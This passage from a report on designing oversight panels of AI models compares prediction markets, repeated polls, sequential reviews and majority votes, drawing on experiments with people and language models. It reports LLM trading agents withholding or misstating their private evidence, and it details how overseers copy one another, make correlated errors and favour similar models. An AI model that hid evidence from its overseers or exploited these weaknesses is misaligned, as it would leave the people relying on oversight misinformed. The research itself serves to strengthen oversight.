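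The design also makes it hard to tell skill from habit, because each version had only one set of actual signals. An agent that simply tends to buy Yes shares will look good in the easy and hard versions, where the answer is yes, and bad in the other two. Something like this happened with the weaker teams, whose prices drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions. Galanis attributes their apparent success in the hard version to noisy trading. Running each version with the answer reversed as well would have helped, much as Mohammadi ran the AI judge on both clean and faulty records.

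### Comments, instructions and feedback

Galanis found that accuracy did not clearly depend on whether agents could post public comments, whether a market lasted three, six or nine rounds, or whether agents were told to maximise their profit in the current round or over the whole market. The starting price also had little effect on average, although it mattered in some of the worst markets in the very hard version.

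According to the theory, every market will reach the truth anyway, so none of this should matter. But in the two harder versions most January markets fell short, which left plenty of room for improvement. Public comments in particular could have let traders solve the puzzle at once. If trader 1 had truthfully written that B and C were both yes, traders 2 and 3 would each have known all three signals.

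The agents often kept their signals private. In the easy market described above, trader 1 began its private note with the fact that A was yes, but in its public comment it mentioned only that it had done some analysis and thought the price too low. Across all the markets with comments, private notes averaged 84 words and public comments 40. Galanis treats the gap as a sign of hoarding, though public comments might be shorter because they are summaries. For a more direct measure, Gemini 3 Flash classified each comment by whether it revealed, withheld or misstated the trader's signal. Agents withheld or misstated their signals more in the three harder versions than in the easy one.

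The agents do not seem to have hidden their signals to protect future profits, although revealing a signal may give such profits away. They were no more open when told to consider only the current round, which removed the reason to hide anything. Traders 1 and 2 were also hardly more open on their last turns, when a trader loses nothing by revealing a signal. Comments did reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market, but this happened in round 6 even when everyone knew that the market would last nine rounds. Those rounds were always trader 3's turns, so the pattern may come from that position. In either case, the agents were not planning around their own last chance to trade.

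These agents withheld evidence when they had nothing to gain by doing so. Designers often hope to make agents open by removing the incentive to hide things, but that may not be enough. An oversight protocol could instead require each overseer to report its findings. The experiments on discussion address whether groups with a common goal share more.

Feedback did not make the markets more accurate either. In 1,728 of the January markets, agents first read a summary of the earlier results, including that stronger models earned more and that comments had not affected accuracy. These agents withheld and misstated more information. Repeated practice had helped human traders, but the AI agents had no memory of earlier markets and read only general lessons from them. They might still benefit from practice with known answers.

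### What stronger models changed

Within the January group, Galanis compared the teams by their average score on a general index of AI capability. Teams with higher scores made smaller errors on average because fewer of their markets went badly wrong, but their median market was no more accurate. Stronger agents also earned more, partly at the expense of weaker ones, since a trader's profit fell as its team's average score rose.

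The April models continued this trend. They almost mastered the easier versions, but in the very hard version the main change was that prices near 0.5 replaced confident errors. The evidence of progress is weaker in the hard version, where the four strongest January teams were right in 44% of markets and confidently wrong in 16%, compared with 51% and 19% for the April teams. With 144 markets in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

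Decisive prices, those close to 0 or 1, were less reliable in the harder versions. In the very hard version, only 38% of the January markets that ended with such a price were on the correct side, though this rose to 62% in April. The figure was 73% in the hard version in April and 100% in the easy and medium versions. Someone acting on a real price would not know which of these situations they were in.

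People have trouble with this kind of reasoning too. Galanis cites Weber (2001), who found that people playing the dirty faces game mostly followed the theory in the simplest case, but did so much less often when it required more steps of reasoning. Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of people in another experiment chose rationally, but only 44% could reason to a third level about other people's rationality, and 22% to a fourth.

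When Galanis asked each model separately to describe the dirty faces puzzle, the answers were fairly accurate, but during trading none of the agents seems to have recognized the game as a version of it. In *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026), most models could solve the standard puzzle even when it appeared in an unfamiliar story, such as one about gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final. Their accuracy fell sharply when each participant could see only a random selection of the others, so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on matching the problem to a known pattern than on working out who knew what. Galanis's agents may have missed that pattern because it appeared as a sequence of prices and trades.

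Traders that reason well but doubt one another could also produce the prices near 0.5. Trader 3 can conclude that C is yes only if it trusts that trader 2 would have moved the price to 1 if C were no. If trader 2 might have missed the inference, an unchanged price is weak evidence, and a cautious trader should not move it all the way to 0. The final prices alone don't show whether the traders reasoned poorly or doubted one another. An experiment could test this by pairing a model with programmed traders that always reason correctly and telling the model that they do.

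These results describe models available by April 2026, and later ones may reason more deeply about other traders. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a related problem. One signal was a coin toss, and the other showed whether the coin matched a hidden yes/no fact. Neither signal was informative alone, and instances that saw only one correctly reported even odds. An instance that saw both recovered 90% of the available information, while multiplying the probabilities from the separate reports recovered none. The experiment shows how much easier the problem is when one instance sees both signals, but it did not test whether one agent could infer the other's signal from a price, so Galanis's question remains open for that model.

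Qian also let agents bet against one another for 40 rounds, carrying their winnings forward. When three agents had readings of the same fact with different amounts of noise, the one with the clean reading always ended up with at least 99.9% of the money, which is sensible because the others had nothing to add. But when two agents had identical signals, one of them sometimes went bankrupt after a single unlucky bet. A company using such a market for oversight should give every overseer a new budget for each case, so that early bad luck doesn't keep anyone from betting on later cases.

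Adding traders does not help if they are copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model trade through the same logarithmic formula, without private signals. The market was right 67.6% of the time, less often than a single copy (70.2%), because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

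### Reading the evidence or reading the verdicts

A reader who has all three signals can solve the very hard version just by counting the yeses, so the pooled benchmark is 100%. The April markets were right 17% of the time. Trading makes the problem harder because trader 3 must work out what trader 2 would have concluded from trader 1's price if C had been different. Overseers who are allowed to share their evidence should give it to one reader instead of making each other guess it from verdicts.

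If the evidence must stay private, the designer can sometimes do the difficult reasoning in advance. For the very hard version, Ostrovsky's voting test gives the numbers to use. Each trader reports −1 after seeing two yeses, +4 after seeing one, and −10 after seeing none. The reports add up to −3 if there are three yeses, +7 if there are two, −2 if there is one, and −30 if there are none. The total is positive exactly when the answer is yes, and no trader has to think about what the others know. The scheme needs honest reports and a designer who knows in advance which combinations of facts matter, and the reports reveal part of the evidence. It cannot work for the two-prefix claim, which is not separable.

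Pooling information would be harder for the payment company than for Galanis's traders, who knew exactly what everyone else had looked at and how the facts determined the answer. If the code reader leaves the price of harm at 50%, the log reader can't tell from the price whether the code contains nothing of interest, the code reader saw the exemption for account 99 and thought it ordinary, or the code reader misunderstood how to trade.

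If a company uses such a market anyway, it should treat a price near 50% as undecided and send the case to someone who can read all the evidence. Under that rule, the April models' caution is useful. In the very hard version, two thirds of the cases would have gone for a full reading. But the rule would not have caught the markets that ended with a confident wrong answer, which made up 10% of the markets in that version and 19% in the hard one.

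## Repeated polls compared with markets when participants are few

Most oversight panels would have between three and ten members, which is too few for a busy market. Hewlett-Packard's internal market for sales forecasts beat the official forecast in six of eight cases, but it had 20 to 30 traders, as Klingert and Meyer (2018) note in *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms*. A small panel can instead use the *Delphi method*, a repeated poll that the RAND Corporation developed in its work for the US Air Force. Members see a summary of everyone's probabilities and revise their own, usually over several rounds. They don't need trading partners, and they don't have to turn their beliefs into a number of shares, a step that some of Galanis's agents did badly.

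### Three students and some coins

*Prediction Markets* (Healy, Linardi and colleagues, 2010) compared a repeated poll with three kinds of market and found that the poll beat the double auction when the information was complex. The details below come from a conference version, *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (2008). Groups of three Caltech undergraduates who were new to the task used each method for eight periods and earned about $35 each.

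In the simple task, the experimenters picked one of two coins at random. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 40%. Each student privately saw between two and four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to estimate the chance that the next flip would be heads. The evidence was weak. A student who saw three heads and one tail should be 86% sure it was the 40% coin, but this raises the forecast only from 30% to 37%.

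The complex task used three coins, tossed together. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%, and one of the 40% coins matched the 20% coin on two tosses in three. The students did not know which coin was in which position. Each saw three, five or seven tosses of all three coins, and the group had to give a probability for each of the eight possible results of the next toss. The number of outcomes made the task complex, but the evidence was still additive because each student's tosses were a separate sample from the same coins.

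The double auction had a claim for each outcome. The automatic price maker was the logarithmic market scoring rule that Galanis used. In the betting pool, as at a racetrack, participants bought tickets on outcomes, and each outcome's share of the tickets served as its probability. In the poll, the three students reported probabilities five times and saw the group's average after each round. They all received the same payment, based on the final average. In the complex task, each student earned 94 cents if that average gave 32% to the result that occurred, and lost 92 cents if it gave 5%.

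Healy and colleagues measured error as the distance between the group's final probabilities and the correct probabilities given everyone's coin flips. The table also shows how often the forecast moved in the wrong direction, and how often the group did better than a person who understood the coins but had seen no flips.

| Method | Error, simple task | Error, complex task | Wrong direction, complex task | Better than ignoring the flips, complex task |
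|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 13 of 32 periods | 0% |
| Automatic price maker | 0.419 | 0.527 | 7 of 32 | 25% |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 7 of 23 with any bets | 4% |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 3 of 32 | 31% |

In the complex task the poll clearly beat the double auction and the betting pool, but its lead over the price maker could be due to chance. The same groups used both the poll and the double auction, so differences between people do not explain the gap between them. But each task had only four such groups, and the statistical tests seem to count every period as a separate observation, even though the same three people produced eight of them.

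More worryingly, the last column shows that even the poll usually did worse than someone who ignored the evidence. In the simple task, the poll and the double auction missed the correct probability by about 13 percentage points on average. A person who always said 30% would never have missed by more than 10 points, because the correct answer always lies between 20% and 40%. The poll was the best of the four methods, but all four did poorly, at least with beginners and weak evidence.

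### Why the poll did better

In their talk, Healy and colleagues gave four reasons. One is that the poll paid everyone the same amount, so nobody could profit by misleading the others. They counted the participants who moved a forecast away from the correct answer and later towards it, and found 14 in the double auction, 12 in the betting pool, 5 with the price maker and 3 in the poll. Participants who were simply confused could have done the same, so the counts are only suggestive.

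The poll also gave people a reason to take part. The experimenters subsidised the poll and the price maker, at a cost of about 35 cents per person per period in the complex task. In a double auction or a betting pool, participants win money from one another, so a careful person should wonder why anyone wants to take the other side. Nobody placed a bet in 9 of the betting pool's 32 complex periods.

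Another problem for the double auction was that three people had to watch eight claims. They made 2.6 trades a minute, compared with 5 in the simple task, and the two busiest claims took 46% of the trades. They also missed easy profits. The chance of three tails is 32% and the chance of three heads is about 5%, whatever order the coins are in, so anyone could have calculated both without seeing any tosses. Yet the double auction's prices for these two outcomes were less accurate than those of any other method. Corgnet and colleagues had success with a design that also offered a claim for each outcome and paid everyone equally, but that design is harder to use with three traders, because adding claims spreads their trading more thinly. Thin trading may not be the whole explanation, though, because prices were not reliably more accurate for the claims that were traded more.

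Finally, the poll averages its members' reports, which limits the damage one person can do. In 21 of the 32 complex periods, the poll ended with a report that was worse than average, but the group's forecast was worse than average in only 8. The double auction's forecast was worse than average in 24. Some of the bad reports may have been deliberate. Because the payment depends on the average, a member who believes 60% and expects the other two to stay at 50% does best by reporting 80%.

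The shared payment does not guarantee honesty either. Healy and colleagues note that the poll has some equilibria in which the group pools all its information and others in which the reports are almost meaningless. Participants who expect the others to report noise have little reason to report carefully themselves.

### Conflicting results for the automatic price maker

The price maker had the largest average error in the simple task, though it beat the double auction in the complex one. Klingert and Meyer point out that its poor result in the simple task conflicts with the result in Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*. In that experiment, groups of three people worked with three linked yes/no variables, and groups of six worked with eight, which have 256 possible combinations. The experiment compared separate markets for single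 variables with two markets in which people could bet on any combination, one of them run by a price maker. It also tested forecasts people made alone and two ways of combining them.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. Even the smaller version had eight combinations, as many as the complex task in which Healy and colleagues also found the price maker better than the double auction. A price maker will trade on any combination without a second trader, which is a large advantage when there are 256 combinations but matters much less when there are only two outcomes and three people can easily find one another.

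The price maker's forecast also depends heavily on whoever trades last. In the simple task, its final forecast was worse than average in 18 of 32 periods, compared with 11 for the double auction. A few confused students could have caused this, especially since different groups used the two methods. Neither experiment tested these explanations separately. When Klingert and Meyer simulated both kinds of market, the price maker produced more trades and steadier prices, but which market was more accurate depended on the task and on the traders' strategies.

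### When repeated reports recover the pooled answer

A second round of reports gives members a chance to work out what the others saw. The table shows what happens if everyone reports honestly, knows how the evidence was generated, and draws every possible inference from the reports. Members report at the same time, and in these four cases they all give the same number.

| Evidence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Pooled answer |
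|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three "harmful" signals, each right two times in three | 67% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Both prefixes are 98, and 98 had a 40% chance | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Galanis's very hard puzzle, with three yeses | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Both prefixes are 98, and 98 had a 50% chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When all three signals are "harmful", each overseer sees that the others also reported 67% and concludes that their signals were "harmful" too. An overseer who only moves towards the average would stay at 67%, because the group already agrees.

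In the prefix examples from the payment company, harm occurs when the two prefixes match. Suppose each prefix is independently 98 with a 40% chance and 99 with a 60% chance. A reader who sees only a 98 reports a 40% chance of harm, and one who sees only a 99 reports 60%. If both report 40%, each can infer from the other's report that both prefixes are 98 and harm is certain, although a simple average of the reports would suggest that the change is probably harmless. If 98 and 99 are equally likely, every reader reports 50%, and repeating the poll never changes the reports.

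The difference between these two cases depends on the exact probabilities. If 98 had a 49% chance instead of 40%, the readers would report 49% or 51%, and rounding to the nearest five points would turn both reports into 50%, removing all the information.

In Galanis's puzzle, each of three traders sees two of the three signals, and the answer is yes only if exactly two signals are yes. All three are in fact yes, and everyone reports 50% in round 1. If there were fewer than two yeses, someone would have seen two noes and reported 0%, so the traders learn that there are at least two. If there were exactly two, the two traders who could see the "no" would report 100% in round 2. Everyone reports 50% again, so the traders can infer that all three signals are yes, and they all report 0% in round 3. A poll that ended as soon as the reports stopped changing would have ended at 50% after round 2.

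McKelvey and Page tested whether people make such inferences. In their model, perfect reasoners act on private information, see a public statistic that summarises everyone's actions, and revise until they have pooled all their information. The participants learned from the statistic but pooled their information incompletely. So a real panel may fall short even where the table shows a poll succeeding.

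### A poll for a small panel of AI overseers

For three to ten overseers with additive evidence, a repeated poll is a sensible starting point. Each overseer should report before seeing any other report, so that its first report reflects only its own evidence. The designer should then show all the individual reports, since an average can hide who found something. The designer should also fix the number of rounds in advance, because the group may still have more to learn after a round in which no report changes.

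If the designer suspects that a combination of facts matters, the poll should ask for the probability of each combination, just as a market could offer a claim on each. The code reader and the log reader would then each rule out two of the four pairs of prefixes, and both could identify the true pair in the next round. Extra claims would spread a market's trading more thinly, a problem that extra poll questions avoid. If nobody suspects that the prefixes matter, a panel would have to exchange documents instead of probabilities.

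This advice rests mainly on studies of people, and some of the poll's advantages may not carry over to AI. A program can require every model to answer, so a subsidy to encourage participation may be unnecessary. Models may also follow eight prices more easily than three students could. Averaging protects a panel from one member's odd mistake, but not from a mistake shared by all copies of a model. And if models tend to move towards the group's average without inferring what the others must have seen, more rounds will produce agreement without making the verdict more accurate.

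Galanis's agents used only the price maker, so we don't know whether they would have done better in a poll. His very hard puzzle would make a useful test, as long as some runs had exactly two yeses, so that agents could not succeed by always ending at 0%.

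## Deciding in sequence and copying those who went before

In a poll, every member gives a first report before seeing anyone else's, but reviews inside a company often happen one after another. For example, the code reader marks a change as harmless, the log reader sees that mark and adds another, and the message reader sees both. Later readers have more information to use, but they may contribute less of their own.

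### How a cascade starts

In an *information cascade*, participants ignore their own signals and copy earlier choices, so their choices add no new information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly and wants to be right.

This example uses the additive signals from the payment case, each of which is right two times in three. The overseers decide in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the signals those verdicts were based on.

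The first overseer reports its own signal, so the second knows what the first saw. If the second has the same signal, it gives the same verdict. If it has the opposite signal, the two cancel and it is undecided. Suppose an undecided overseer follows its own signal.

The third overseer can then work out both earlier signals. If the first two verdicts were "harmful" and its own signal is "harmless", the evidence is two signals against one and the probability of harm is two thirds. Its verdict should be "harmful", as it would be if its own signal were "harmful" too. The third verdict therefore adds no information, and the fourth overseer is in the same position as the third, as is every overseer after that. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third overseer relies on its own signal, as the first did.

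Two overseers in a row are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. A split restarts the process, so two verdicts eventually match, and they are four times as likely to be right as wrong. One sequence in five therefore ends in a wrong cascade, however many overseers follow. If undecided overseers tossed a coin, two sequences in seven would end that way.

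The table compares the last overseer's accuracy with the pooled benchmark.

| Overseers | Last verdict in the sequence | Pooled benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% |
| 10 | 79% | 86% |
| 20 | 80% | 94% |

With three overseers, deciding in sequence loses no accuracy, because the one ignored signal could not have changed the majority. Even with five, the loss is small. The greater danger with a small panel is overestimating how much evidence its agreement provides. If ten overseers in a row return a verdict of "harmless", a manager who treats the verdicts as independent will put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The correct odds are 4 to 1, since only the first two verdicts carried any information.

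The low odds also make a cascade fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fads can end suddenly. If everyone could see two new signals against the ten verdicts, the odds would return to even.

### Guessing urns for money

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six participants then took turns, each privately seeing one ball from the urn and announcing which urn they thought it was. A correct guess earned two dollars and a wrong one earned nothing.

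Cascades formed in this experiment. *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reviews a dozen such experiments and reports that people in this one followed a cascade 73% of the time when their own ball contradicted it. Of 45 sequences, about 64% contained a cascade that lasted to the sixth guess, and another 27% contained one that somebody broke.

A sequence of six is too short to show whether cascades last. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reports on much longer sequences, in which cascades usually didn't last. The working-paper version describes sequences of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, who earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. With 40 students and signals that are right two times in three, the theory predicts that practically every sequence will settle into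 a single, permanent cascade. Only 8 of 60 did. The average sequence had nearly four cascades, each about eight guesses long. With weaker signals, right five times in nine, none of the 56 sequences of 40 students settled.

The breaks were useful to those who came later. Across all the sequences, 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a signal that contradicted it, so a break was good evidence of such a signal. In the 60 sequences just described, a wrong cascade that broke gave way to a correct one 20% of the time, while a correct cascade gave way to a wrong one only 1.3% of the time. More often, the same cascade formed again. But the people who broke cascades reduced their own chances of being right. If everyone before them had reasoned correctly, someone with a contrary signal would be right two times in three by following the cascade and one time in three by breaking it.

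### People copy too little

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that the participants were weighing the evidence. In their own experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did. The rule and correct reasoning lead to the same choice in many situations, so a cascade experiment can seem to confirm the theory even when many participants are using a simpler rule.

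Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged participants a small fee for a signal. In theory, only the first person should buy one. The second person can copy the first and be right two times in three. A signal that agrees with the first choice changes nothing, and one that disagrees leaves the second person undecided, so the signal is never worth its price. The same is true for everyone after that. Participants bought far more signals than this. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated that people's inferences became noisier with each further step of reasoning such as "what did she think that he had seen?", and that people used only short chains of these steps.

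The extra purchases looked wasteful for the buyers, but without them no new evidence would have entered. For AI overseers, the equivalent of the fee is the computation needed to read the record. An overseer that can see a colleague's verdict has a reason to skim its own part of the record, and a company that wanted only to save computing costs might even train it to do so.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled the data from 13 experiments and asked which choice would have earned the most in each situation, given how people behaved. When participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal, they did so less than half the time. Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper reports that they earned 53% of the possible payoff in those situations, only slightly more than they would have earned by guessing. On average, they gave up their own signal only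 when the odds against it were more than two to one, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

In the basic game, a third participant who sees two matching choices and has a contrary signal faces odds of exactly two to one against that signal, if the first two reasoned correctly. The average person would therefore be undecided at the very point where, in theory, cascades begin. The exact threshold is somewhat uncertain because Weizsäcker's method estimates quantities that the experimenters had fixed and announced, such as the reliability of the signals. This could make people look less rational than they were.

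### Changing only the reward

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, used the same game to test three payment rules. Participants decided in random order, and each had a private signal and knew all the earlier decisions. Under the first rule, they earned money for being right themselves, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment. Under the second, everyone earned money if the majority of the decisions was right. Under the third, participants earned something for being right but more for agreeing with the majority.

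The first rule produced cascades again. Hung and Plott's participants, in groups of ten, followed a cascade against their own signal 77% of the time, according to Drehmann and colleagues' review. Cascades were much rarer under the majority rule, but the conformity rule produced a substantial number.

A panel of five shows why the majority rule encourages overseers to reveal their private signals. Suppose the first two overseers have said "harmful" and the third has a "harmless" signal. If the third also says "harmful", that verdict has a majority, and the panel is right 67% of the time. If the third says "harmless" and the last two report their own signals, the panel will say "harmless" only if both of them do too. The panel is then right 74% of the time. Reporting its own signal therefore improves the panel's accuracy but lowers the third overseer's own chance of being right from 67% to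 33%, so it should copy only if it is rewarded for its own verdict rather than the panel's.

The conformity rule has the opposite effect, and copying starts one step earlier. When the second overseer's signal contradicts the first verdict, both answers are equally likely to be true, so even a tiny bonus for agreement is enough to make it copy. The second overseer therefore gives the same verdict whatever its signal, which tells the third nothing new. The third has only the first verdict to weigh against its own signal, so it copies for the same reason. If every overseer behaves this way, the panel's verdict depends on the first signal alone and is right 67% of the time, whatever the panel's size. Hung and Plott had in mind proceedings in which people have an incentive to match other people's reports. Schemes that reward AI overseers for agreeing with their peers create the same incentive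 unless they are carefully designed to avoid it.

*Information Cascades Revisited* (2012), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, suggests paying everyone only for the accuracy of the final guess. All but the last participant should then report their own signals, and the last should go with the majority of all the signals. In the payment example, this would raise the accuracy of a ten-member panel's final guess from 79% to 86%.

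However, people may not think that far ahead. Drehmann and colleagues ran an internet experiment in which some participants earned more when later people made the same choice they had. Participants paid attention to what earlier people had done and mostly ignored how later people would respond. Hung and Plott's participants may have revealed their signals under the majority rule simply because saying what you saw seems natural in a vote.

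### Language models that decide in turn

If people's stubbornness keeps human cascades short, a panel of AI overseers may have less protection. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports on chains of language-model agents that decide whether to approve or deny applications. Models with 70 billion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and their error correction rate was below 0.1%. The paper describes the first agent's decision as passing unchanged down the chain. If the payment overseers behaved like that, the panel would be right 67% of the time however many overseers it had, which is worse than cascade theory predicts and no better than one overseer alone.

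Agreement on that scale doesn't by itself prove copying, because agents built on the same model that read the same application might reach the same decision without seeing each other's verdicts. To test for copying, an experimenter has to run each agent alone on the same evidence, then count how many verdicts change when it sees the earlier ones. The paper defines a cascade as earlier positions predicting the final decision better than the evidence does. Testing for that also requires enough cases in which the evidence and the earlier positions favor different decisions.

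Agents acting as risk managers also tended to take an earlier agent's description of a risk as, for example, "slightly elevated but acceptable" as a warning. Their denials were 23% higher than when they received the same data in neutral language. An overseer's phrasing can therefore influence the next overseer even if the first never states a verdict.

Models can also fail by sending the wrong signal. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to repeat published experiments on human behaviour, including one by Kremer and Debo in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that will arrive late. Some consumers are informed, and the others can learn from what they do. This was the only experiment in the sample that no model fully reproduced. Some models playing informed consumers did not act on their information as they should have, so the others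 had little to learn from. Other models noticed that informed consumers were present but responded in the wrong direction. If a sequence of AI overseers does badly, the problem may therefore be the early verdicts, the way later overseers read them, or both, and the final verdict won't show which.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by using scripted earlier opinions. In one task, a model classifies a startup as suited to venture capital or to conservative investment, with the two equally likely at the start. The model receives one private fact that is right 70% of the time and the opinions of one to three analysts, each also right 70% of the time. If the analysts judged independently, one who disagrees with the private fact cancels it, two who disagree have a 70% chance of being right, and three have an 84% chance. Comparing a model's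 choices with these figures shows whether it gives the analysts' opinions too much or too little weight. Similar tasks use a medical diagnosis, with facts right two times in three, and a criminal case, with facts right 55% of the time. The study attributes conformity to two processes and concludes that uncertainty changes how they operate.

The model is told how reliable each analyst is, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can allow for the third analyst having copied the first two, as happens in a cascade. The design could be extended to test this by telling the model in one version that the analysts worked separately, and in another that each had seen the earlier opinions. A model that gave the three analysts the same weight in both versions would be making the manager's mistake of counting ten copied verdicts as ten independent opinions.

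### Overseers who review in turn

The simplest remedy is to hide earlier verdicts from each overseer until it has committed to its own. When the evidence is additive and errors are independent, counting the verdicts then gives the pooled benchmark. The company also has to hide comments and labels, since a phrase such as "slightly elevated" can reveal the verdict.

Hiding earlier verdicts from later overseers takes extra time and computing, because later overseers cannot follow up on what earlier ones found and several may do the same work. A company can save some of that time and computing by having the program that runs the panel count the verdicts as they come in. If the program stops as soon as one verdict leads by two, it needs 3.6 overseers on average and is right 80% of the time, slightly better than a fixed panel of five. Waiting for a lead of three takes seven overseers on average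 and raises the accuracy to 89%. These figures, too, assume independent errors.

Rewarding the panel's accuracy requires somebody to find out eventually whether the panel was right. Such a reward also weakens each overseer's reason to work. In a panel of five that report their own signals, one verdict changes the outcome only when the other four are split evenly, which happens 30% of the time, so a careless overseer often has no effect on the reward. The company also cannot judge individual overseers by how often they agree with the final verdict, because under the rule some of them must dissent when they are probably wrong. And AI overseers may not respond to a reward that they only read about, just as Galanis's trading agents were no more open when they had no reason to hide anything.

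A third remedy is to pass on evidence instead of conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues' cascade depends on later participants seeing earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If they could see the signals, the tenth participant would know all ten and no information would be lost. Drehmann and colleagues tested this with people and found modest gains. In the main version of their experiment, the share of choices that matched correct reasoning rose from 66% to 72% when participants could also see all earlier signals. Among 267 management consultants, it rose from 68% to 78%. In a version with even starting odds, it fell from 78% to 76%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because in the general pool the groups that saw signals had ten members while most of the others had twenty, and people did better in shorter sequences.

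*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) uses a cleaner design that would suit AI overseers. Members of a group guess the colour of an urn over many rounds, and each gets a new signal every round that is right 60% of the time. Depending on the treatment, members see nothing from one another, the others' signals, both signals and guesses, or only guesses. Members who see only guesses could still share almost all their signals by guessing according to their latest signal in every round but the last. An oversight protocol could make that easy by scoring only the final verdict.

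Passing on evidence should help most when the evidence is complementary, a case none of these urn experiments tested. A note from the code reader about the exempt accounts would let the log reader recognise the supplier payment, which no sequence of verdicts could do. Even a panel of three, which loses nothing by deciding in sequence when the evidence is additive, has much to gain from sharing complementary evidence.

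Evidence takes longer to read than a verdict, though, and the log reader may not be allowed to pass on customers' bank details. Whoever writes the note may also leave out the number that matters. The company can limit the note's influence by having each overseer commit to a verdict on its own part before reading the others' findings, then give a second verdict. It then pays for two judgments from every overseer, but it can see which verdicts changed and why.

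## Voting, and errors that overseers share

If the overseers commit to their verdicts separately, a company can count the verdicts as votes. This works well when overseers make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones, which limits how much a larger panel helps.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what economists now call the jury theorem. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters join, approaching 100%. In the payment company, where each signal is right two times in three, a majority vote of three is right 74% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 86% of the time.

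The first condition is that each overseer is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of nine 27%. An overseer that is reliable on average can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of case. In the story of account 99, each reader sees only part of the problem and votes "harmless", so assigning more readers to each source would only add more wrong votes.

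The second condition is independence. Once we know whether the change is harmful, learning that one overseer is wrong must not make the others more likely to be wrong. Independent overseers will still agree often, because their judgments all depend on whether the change is in fact harmful.

### Counting effective votes

*Error correlation*, written r, measures how strongly the mistakes of two overseers move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the two always err on the same cases. For a panel, r is the average over all pairs. A formula from survey statistics converts it into an effective number of votes for a panel of n overseers:

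effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. Each error counts as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and v is the variance of one overseer's record. Among m independent overseers, the share who are wrong has a variance of v/m. Among n overseers with correlated errors, it has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number of votes is the m that makes the two variances equal.

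Nine overseers with an r of 0.6 therefore count as 9/5.8, or about 1.6, independent votes. Adding more overseers would hardly help, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the same limit for any group of AI judges whose errors stay positively correlated.

The effective number of votes does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose nine overseers are each right two times in three and r is 0.6. If they all share one verdict in 60% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 74% of the time. Suppose instead that all nine are right on an easy 55% of cases, and each is independently wrong 73% of the time on the others. Individual accuracy and r are the same as before, but the majority is right only 57% of the time, less often than one overseer alone. On the hard cases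 the overseers fail the competence condition, so voting makes the wrong verdict more likely.

### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

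How often two models agree when both are wrong is a different quantity from r, which measures whether they fail on the same questions. If two models fail independently, but each question has one tempting wrong option that both choose whenever they fail, they agree every time both are wrong, yet r is 0. If they fail on exactly the same questions but pick among three wrong options at random, they agree on about a third of those questions, and r is 1. With only two possible verdicts, "harmful" and "harmless", two wrong overseers always agree, so only r is informative. Agreement on wrong answers matters more when overseers must name the fault, because overseers who give the same wrong explanation can win a vote they would lose if their explanations differed.

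*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. The measure treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

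Similarity between an overseer and the system it judges can also bias the judgment. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model performed better.

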